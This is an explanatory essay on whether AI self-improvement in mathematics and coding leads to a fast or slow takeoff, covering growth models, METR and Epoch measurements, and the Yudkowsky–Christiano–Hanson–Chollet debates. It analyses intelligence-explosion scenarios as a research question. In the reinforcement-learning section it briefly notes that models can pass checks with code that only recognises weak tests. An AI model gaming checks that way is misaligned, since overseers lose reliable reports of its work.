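# Fast or slow takeoff: would AI's gains in mathematics and coding keep accelerating, or meet diminishing returns?

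## What do "fast takeoff", "slow takeoff" and "diminishing returns" mean?

In writing about artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect takeoff to last months or less, because AI that is good at building AI would speed up its own development. Others expect each improvement to take more work than the last, which would stretch takeoff over years or stop it partway.

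The argument for a fast takeoff dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

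Good's argument assumes, without saying so, that the step repeats, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Good's argument doesn't establish how large each step is. If each new machine finds smaller improvements than the last, AI capability may level off a little above where it began. Ord calls this process recursive self-improvement whether or not it leads to an intelligence explosion, and includes cases where people still do most of the work. The AI company Anthropic uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

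### Fast and slow takeoff

The meanings of "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" have changed. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" in his book *Superintelligence* if it lasted minutes to days, "moderate" if it lasted months or years, and "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries. A fast takeoff now usually means one lasting days to months, and a slow takeoff means one lasting years, with large effects visible along the way.

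Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output now grows a little under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth at more than six times today's rate.

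By this test, nearly all of economic history has been slow. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such times only before 3000 BC, and output figures that old are very rough.

Christiano expects the pattern to hold because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it tends to come first, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already change the economy greatly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff, disagrees. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on their debate, recounts the main counterexamples. No slightly worse atomic bomb preceded the atomic bomb. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, yet only the second increase led to mathematics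 and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so it left large gains unused, whereas AI companies look for every gain in usefulness. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether weaker systems will already have transformed the world before very powerful AI arrives. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

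Yudkowsky also objects to measuring takeoff by world output. Regulators can keep driverless cars off the road for years after the cars work, but an AI system can improve inside a laboratory without their approval. World output could therefore keep growing as before while AI improved rapidly. This seems right, and it makes Christiano's definition better suited to dating a takeoff afterwards than to noticing one under way.

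"Slow" is a misleading word for the takeoff Christiano describes. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, studied how quickly AI would improve as it approached and passed human level. According to the summary in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and would become far better than people at nearly every cognitive task within another year. This counts as a gradual takeoff, and it has AI further along at every moment before the end than a sudden takeoff, in which little happens until the final jump.

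### Growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so its doubling time is constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks.

Ord illustrates the last kind with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Human engineers had been doubling the speed of computers every couple of years. If AI takes over their work, each doubling makes the AI engineers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed.

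| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16.0 |

The right-hand column is a smooth curve through Solomonoff's doublings. After one year its value is the lowest of the three, and after two years all three are equal. Someone with two years of slightly noisy data could not tell which curve progress was following.

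Infinite speed is a sign that the growth model has stopped fitting reality, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach it. Each trip round the loop takes time, because the next model has to be trained or the next chip manufactured. If that time has a minimum, growth can speed up for a while but cannot become infinite by any fixed date. Ord thinks it plausible that the curve would then settle into a steady exponential at machine speed and finally flatten into an S-shape. Rising growth rates alone don't imply infinite speed either. A quantity that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is growing faster than exponentially, but it stays finite forever if the pattern continues.

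### Measures of AI progress

All of this assumes there is a number to plot, and researchers use several. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a method achieves with a given amount of computing. A company that triples its chips and also finds a training method that needs half the computing has six times the effective compute. The measure suits economic models because it puts hardware and software on one scale. It measures ability less well because, as Ord points out, even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kind of AI good at work whose quality no algorithm can score.

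The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long human experts take over each of a set of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need far less time. The measure stops working when the tasks become too easy for the models. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Ord notes that an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on tasks of this kind.

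A capabilities index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which borrows from educational testing, where statisticians compare pupils who sat different exams. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model gains more from doing well on hard tests, and the scale can continue after the older tests become too easy. Anthropic keeps an internal version (AECI). According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI is based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones.

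A claim that AI is accelerating has to specify a scale, because ability has no natural unit. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the statistical model determines the size of a point. Ord gives an example from chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithmic scale.

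### Fast, accelerating and self-sustaining

People often confuse three claims about AI: that its progress is fast, that its progress is accelerating, and that it would keep accelerating even without additional chips or staff.

Progress can be very fast without accelerating. Ord observes that if AI sped research up tenfold and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. That would be disruptive, and dangerous in many of the ways an intelligence explosion would be.

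A claim of acceleration needs evidence that the rate of progress has risen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this directly on four measures. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises towards infinity, and scored each curve on how well it predicted later results not used in the fitting. The ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That looks more like a single increase in the rate than continuous acceleration, though several other curves predicted nearly as well and Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

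Neither result directly shows whether the acceleration could sustain itself, because AI companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people at the same time. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says an apparent speed-up may have come from an unusually large rise in training compute that companies cannot sustain. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for acceleration that sustains itself through better software alone, with the number of chips and human staff fixed.

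In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that model improvement was accelerating, with the time horizon doubling roughly every four months instead of every seven. In September, in the safety report for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, the company said it saw no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its own progress. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic reported that progress had sped up but did not credit AI with doubling its pace.

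Holding staff fixed matters because a growing workforce can hide diminishing returns, where each further equal gain takes more effort than the one before. Suppose a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its software every year for four years, while its staff grows from 100 researchers in the first year to 200, 400 and then 800. Efficiency grows exponentially, but the first doubling took 100 researcher-years and the fourth took 800. If hiring stops at 800 and the effort needed keeps doubling, the fifth doubling requires 1,600 researcher-years and so takes two years, the sixth takes four, and the seventh takes eight.

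Economists know this pattern well. According to Ord, Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that new ideas get steadily harder to find, and that technology has kept growing exponentially because the population has too.

AI could change this outcome by doing the research itself. If AI systems did all the laboratory's research, and each doubling of efficiency let the same chips run twice as many of them, the yearly doublings could continue without any hiring. They would come faster or slower depending on how steeply the research needed for each doubling rose. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* quotes a rough calculation of how fast this could go. If 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. The calculation assumes that a doubling will take a hundred times as much work, 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI matches human researchers. It also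 assumes enough chips to run 100 million AI researchers at that point, and puts the next doubling at about a month (straight division gives nearer two weeks). Every input is a guess, but the calculation shows that severe diminishing returns and a sudden burst of progress can occur together, at least for the first few doublings.

### Why mathematics and coding

Computers can often check work in mathematics and coding. They can run a program against a set of tests, compare a numerical answer with the known one, or verify a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and is rewarded for the successful ones. Automatic checking suits this kind of training because no person has to grade the attempts. Much recent progress has relied on such automatic rewards, and Ord thinks performance may level off where they are missing.

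Epoch AI's measurements fit that account. The three measures that showed acceleration draw mainly on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, built from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. This result is weak evidence, however, because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

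AI research also consists largely of coding and mathematics. Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, which is mostly writing code and running the machines, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The methods are mathematical, since training a neural network is an optimisation problem and most of the computing goes into multiplying large tables of numbers. Ord lists early cases in which AI improved both, with better optimisation algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply such tables in 2022. Gains in mathematics or coding could therefore help improve AI itself, unlike gains in, say, translation.

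The overlap is incomplete. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its ability to choose which goals to pursue. No test suite can grade that choice in advance, and finding out whether it was a good one may take months of further work.

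## Why might AI pass humans quickly in mathematics and programming?

Several people have contributed to the argument that AI will race past humans in mathematics and programming and then use those skills to improve itself. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Humans did not evolve to do algebra or write code, so an AI that matches us at ordinary tasks should far exceed us at these.
2. Computers can check mathematics and code automatically, so an AI can practise both without human teachers.
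3. Companies can copy software and run it faster, so one capable AI quickly becomes many.
4. AI can put these skills into building better AI, which then has more skill to put in.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, an AI could become the best mathematician in the world and then stay at that level. There would be a takeoff only if premise 4 also held.

### Premise 1: humans did not evolve for algebra or code

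People see, walk and talk with little effort because evolution refined the brain for these tasks over millions of years, but it did not refine the brain for calculus. Yudkowsky applied this thought to programming with his idea of a "codic cortex", a part of an AI's mind that would perceive code as directly as we perceive objects. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explains that he meant the comparison with the brain's visual cortex to be exact. The codic cortex would detect small features of a program, then larger ones, then the overall structure, but it would not decide what program to write.

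Yudkowsky compares human programmers, who lack a built-in sense for code, to a blind painter placing one pixel at a time. He concludes that an AI with such a sense might beat humans at programming before it matched them overall.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong links this idea to "hard takeoff", or fast takeoff. The commenter argues that by the time an AI matches humans at the things we evolved to do, it will be far beyond us in mathematics and engineering, so there would be no long period in which AI was roughly our equal at everything. Another commenter suspects that people expect AI to master mathematics late only because so few humans are good at it, as was once the case with chess.

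According to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, computers handle the bookkeeping in programming much faster than people do, but there is no reason to expect them to have a special advantage in the hard part, which is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is supposed to model. Humans have also improved greatly at programming by inventing better languages, so that a few lines now do the work of a whole box of 1970s punched cards. The essay also describes how researchers in "automatic programming" tried to turn ordinary specifications into working code, a field that disappeared in the 1980s. One veteran blamed the need for computers to understand English, which would have required solving AI in general.

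That veteran's diagnosis has held up well. Language models, which learned English and programming together, now write good code without anyone having built a codic cortex.

The order of events still looks somewhat as premise 1 predicts. The economics blog Noahpinion observed that AI had affected mathematicians before truck drivers in 2026, when American long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier. But mathematics is also unusually easy to check, which could explain the same order. A skill that humans did not evolve and computers cannot check would help separate the two explanations, and choosing which AI experiments are worth running may be one. The gaps that Anthropic reported in this skill support the checking explanation, although one could object that judging what is worth doing is a very old human skill.

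### Premise 2: computers can grade the answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks starts with a model that has already read a great deal of text and can make a reasonable attempt at a problem. Training then goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect problems that come with an automatic checker.
2. The model writes many attempts at each problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
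3. The checker gives each attempt a mark, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training software compares each mark with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the model so that better-than-average attempts become more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The improved model tries again, and researchers add harder problems as the old ones become easy.

In a common version of step 4, the adjustment is proportional to

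Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the mark for attempt i, R̄ is the average mark, and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to writing that attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the model's internal numbers to raise that probability fastest. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 pass. The average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all 16 pass, or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

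Problems are useful for training when the model solves them some of the time. As it improves, it occasionally solves problems that were once out of reach, and it can then learn from those successes. People supply the problems and ways to check the answers, but they don't have to write solutions. The model can therefore also find methods that no person has used.

The game of Go shows how far such practice can take a program. Human masters learn from stronger players and a huge stock of past games, and the program AlphaGo also began with those games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games and played against itself. After three days it was far better than any human, as Yudkowsky recounts in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

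Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because the rules settle who won and a program playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength. In mathematics, a person or another program has to keep supplying problems of suitable difficulty. A model can also pass automatic checks without solving the problem properly, either by writing code that only recognises the cases in a weak set of tests or by reaching the right number through bad reasoning. Formal proof checkers rule out bad reasoning, but they don't assess whether a theorem is worth proving.

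It also matters whether skill learned this way carries over to work that no program can mark. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, hints that it may. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, and three former medallists graded them. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company did not rely on a narrow method built for the task. This is weak evidence, however, because OpenAI may well have trained the model on proofs that people or other models had marked.

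### Premise 3: software can be copied and sped up

A mathematician takes about twenty years to train, and each new one has to start from the beginning, whereas a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. Noahpinion makes this point about the whole economy, arguing that the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but a society can add artificial ones by paying for more data centres.

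Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is a mind running a million times faster than ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and live through the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. Chip designers used to need about a year and a half to double the density of transistors. Such minds would need 47 seconds if thinking speed were the only limit. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that other inputs would limit progress long before it became that fast. Yudkowsky expects AI to gain more from being smarter than from being faster.

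Running many copies of an AI model probably helps more in mathematics and programming than almost anywhere else, because a reliable checker can pick out one correct answer among many failures. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one valid proof, and 500 give more than 99%. A thousand opinions on foreign policy are less useful, because nobody can quickly tell which one is right. More copies don't automatically produce deeper thought, though. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on each move. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots.

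### Premise 4: skill can go back into building AI

When an AI works on improving itself, the key quantity is what Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is the extra thinking ability the AI gains when it uses its existing ability to build larger, faster or better-designed minds.

He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, the reaction grows by itself. In Fermi's reactor that average, k, was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 even without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth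 of a second.

An AI that had to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement would grow slowly even with good returns, much as delayed neutrons slow the growth of a nuclear chain reaction. If it could rewrite its own software or get access to more existing computers, it would not have to wait for factories.

Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. In one, an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more work. For example, an AI might put in 1,000 units of work and get back the natural logarithm of that number, about 6.91 units. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, its return rises only to 6.915. Further rounds add almost nothing, and millions of artificial geniuses would accomplish little more than one.

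In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows exponentially. Growth speeds up as AI does more of the work, but no single system matters much. In an "intelligence explosion", one AI gets large returns quickly and pulls far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky's case for the explosion relies partly on human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution had apparently not run into steeply diminishing returns. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from growth since farming began to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison greatly oversimplified. It also concerns a different process, and how easily natural selection turned one kind of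 brain into another is weak evidence of how hard the next improvement to a language model will be.

The reactor model has a weakness too, because discoveries don't vanish as neutrons do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* proposes a simpler picture, in which Elon Musk replaces his brain with an equally able computer that he can edit, and then studies AI in seclusion. Suppose he takes a year to find an improvement worth one IQ point. The next might take longer, because he has already found the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. Premise 4 leads to a fast takeoff only if, repeatedly, the added intelligence speeds up his search more than the growing difficulty slows it. Economists can write this condition as an equation.

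### Hanson: many small improvements, widely shared

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a small team, or a single AI, could leap ahead by improving its own tools. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the 2008 blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this.

Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. Engelbart then led a team that built such tools, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. If such tools could set off a takeoff, Engelbart's team was a good place for one to start. But its inventions did not make it radically more productive, even at inventing, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

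Hanson argues that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Competitors also learn from one another. He thinks this is why farming and industry spread among many groups, while the first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every rival.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop lacked "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse helps an engineer without changing the engineer's brain. Hanson said he still did not see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams do.

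The Engelbart case seems to be stronger evidence against one team taking over the world than against rapid progress overall. If AI research needs thousands of small insights, thousands of copies of an AI could look for them at once, and leaks would spread the results between companies. Insights that depend on months of use by customers would still arrive slowly. Hanson also expects rapid change. In a 1998 model of an economy run by computer copies of human brains, he calculated that output would double every few months.

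### Christiano: a mediocre self-improver first

Christiano responds to premise 4 by arguing that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will exist before AI that is great at it. The mediocre version will already have sped up research, and before that, a weaker one will have sped it up slightly. He expects runaway growth eventually, but denies that self-improvement adds a sudden jump.

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted that AI systems will get continuously better at advancing AI without human input. Researchers could test this by measuring that ability over time. He expects that when AI takes over from human researchers, it will at first improve AI at about the pace they had reached.

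Yudkowsky objects that "before" could mean five days instead of five years. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building crude AI, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution. He also thinks Christiano misunderstands feedback loops. The reactor barely changes between k = 0.999 and k = 1.001, but the reaction dies out at 0.999 and grows without limit at 1.001.

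Yudkowsky also argues that a version only slightly behind in design can be far behind in ability (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He notes that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go. An earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 necessary ideas without having 95% of the ability. Similarly, an hour before the Chicago reactor went critical, a nearly critical version existed and produced no useful power.

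AI might be able to do most, but not all, of AI research. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for a few of the problems. It also mentions Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code and had probably already made AI research a little easier.

Events since then favour Christiano on timing. OpenAI released Codex in 2021, and five years later Anthropic still did not credit AI with doubling the pace of its own progress, so the stage of mediocre self-improvement has lasted years. Evidence from work in general also supports him. In an MIT study of thousands of tasks from across the American economy, Neil Thompson, Matthias Mertens and colleagues found that AI's ability rose steadily instead of in sudden surges, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than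 thought* (2026).

Neither fact refutes Yudkowsky's point about feedback. An AI that helps develop better AI could improve smoothly and still push that development past the threshold where it becomes self-sustaining, and the measurements might look ordinary until shortly before then.

### Chollet: intelligence has an optimum

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and specialises in measuring what AI can do, thinks intelligence cannot keep rising indefinitely. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where further polishing changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere. Chollet thinks the smartest people are fairly close to that point. He accepts that machines will have more speed and memory, but thinks people can get much of the same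 benefit from their tools.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the blog also quotes, argue that some events depend too much on chance for anyone to forecast them well, and they expect AI to do no better than trained people at forecasting elections. That seems plausible for elections, but the argument applies much less to mathematics and programming, where chance plays no part in whether a proof is valid. Narayanan and Kapoor also give chess as a case where AI far surpasses people.

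Even near the optimum, small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal in long chains of reasoning. If a mathematician makes an error in 1% of steps, the chance of a flawless argument falls to one half after 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, it takes 693 steps. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is only a slight polish of Chollet's ball, but it lets one trust arguments ten times as long.

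In a 2017 essay, Chollet also argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers in MIRI's reply that nearly all of those problems are pure noise, unlike the real world. He gives the example of predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which works only for coins with that bias. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of one in six. After a few hundred tosses, it does nearly as well on any biased coin as someone who knew the bias from the start. Some learners are therefore more general than others in any world with patterns, and nothing suggests that humans are the most general learners possible.

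Chollet could accept all this and still be right that a limit exists. The dispute is over how far below it people are, and Noahpinion's argument doesn't depend on the answer. Even if AI never became much smarter than the best humans, companies could run enormous numbers of copies and have them find patterns in more data than any person could hold in mind. Premise 3 could therefore account for much of a takeoff even if Chollet is right about individual minds.

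### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

Premise 1 suggests that AI should pass quickly through the range of human ability at anything humans did not evolve to do. Chess and Go are good tests of this because neither existed in our evolutionary past.

| Skill | Earlier level | Later level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 years |
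| Chess | Competent amateur, 1984 | Above the best human, 2005 | 21 years |
| Go | Beginner or better, 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | At least 30 years |
| Competition mathematics | IMO silver-medal standard, 2024 | Just enough for IMO gold, 2025 | 1 year |
| Research mathematics | Just enough for IMO gold, 2025 | Disproof of an 87-year-old conjecture, 2026 | About 1 year |
| Programming | Codex, a coding assistant, 2021 | Level with skilled people on METR's tests, late 2026 | About 5 years |

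AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing with a 1957 program rated about 800, a typical beginner's score, though that figure comes from a chart without a source. The end date is better supported, with a program's rating first passing the highest human rating in 2006. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a 1997 match, but one match doesn't prove greater strength overall.

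An AI that starts at the level of a competent amateur needs less time to pass the best humans. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* begins its record in 1984 with a program rated 1631, a little above the average player, and shows programs passing the best human players by 2005. Each program ran on the hardware of its day, and processor speed rose from 4 MHz in 1984 to 1,200 MHz in 2005, so much of the gain probably came from faster chips.

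AI took at least as long to cross the human range in Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him.

AI therefore took decades to go from beginner to champion at two skills that evolution did not refine. It progressed faster on at least one test of vision, which evolution refined for hundreds of millions of years. AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying images. That range is much narrower than beginner to champion, so the comparison is rough. Still, premise 1 would lead one to expect the opposite. The history better fits the weaker claim that AI does not stop at the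 human level once it gets there. Chess programs, for example, kept improving for years after 2006.

Go's three decades are consistent with AlphaGo Zero's three days because the decades include the time people spent inventing the method and waiting for fast enough chips, while the three days cover one training run after both were available. A researcher who expects AI to take over the inventing will naturally give more weight to the three days.

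AI has improved at mathematics much faster than some researchers expected. In 2021 Alexander Wei, later a researcher at OpenAI, predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a standard test of competition-style problems, by July 2025, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reports that an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems that July. A Google model solved the same five of the six problems.

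Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the IMO result is less impressive. The five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The score was also only just enough for gold, some way below the best contestants' scores.

Christiano describes his bet with Yudkowsky on this contest in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Both thought gold was unlikely, but since Yudkowsky considered it about twice as likely as Christiano did, a gold medal is modest evidence for his view.

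Research mathematics followed within about a year. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help understand the result, according to Noahpinion. AI has now solved individual problems like this one that the best humans had not. It is harder to say when AI passes them at mathematics as a whole, because research also includes deciding which questions to ask.

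The point at which AI passes humans is hardest to date in programming, which has no rating list or world champion. In 2021 Codex could help a programmer write code faster. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on its harder, checkable tasks. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled professionals it tested, though METR did not seek out the world's best programmers. AI has therefore passed many working programmers on well-specified tasks, roughly five years after it became useful to them, but it is still unclear how it compares with the best.

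## When would self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?

Whether AI research speeds itself up or slows down depends on two numbers in the equation behind the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI can stand for the efficiency of its software, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each.

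The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.

The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If the human staff stays the same size, growth slows as A rises for any β above zero. For example, if β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 2^(−0.4), or about 76%, of what it was.

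### Letting AI supply the labour

Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If the company buys no more chips, C is constant and only A changes. As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to software research, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

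The same ratio describes research by humans, so people can estimate it before AI takes over the work. For staff and efficiency both to grow at steady rates, L^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means that efficiency doubles λ/β times each time staff doubles. A laboratory that doubles its staff once a year and its efficiency twice a year therefore has an r of 2. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference from such figures, which is that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the loop should explode once better algorithms supply the researchers. As the title indicates, Epoch AI thinks limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay this.

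An intelligence explosion can happen despite diminishing returns, as a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of AIs only doubles. If the number of papers needed grew but less than doubled each time, progress would speed up.

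If the second doubling instead takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the work keeps rising by half each time, every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. At the border between them, each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so the time per doubling stays the same.

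### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and λ is 0.6. After each doubling, the larger workforce speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.6, while the harder problems slow it down by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes q = 2^(β−0.6) times as long as the one before.

| β | r | q | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
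| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.871 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.149 | 6 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

The totals come from the formula for a geometric series, 6 × (1 − q^10)/(1 − q). When β is 0.4, q^10 is 2^(−2), or 0.25, so the total is 6 × 0.75/0.1294 = 34.8 months. When β is 0.8, q^10 is 4, and the total is 6 × 3/0.1487 = 121.0 months. When β is 0.6, all ten terms are 6, so the total is 60 months.

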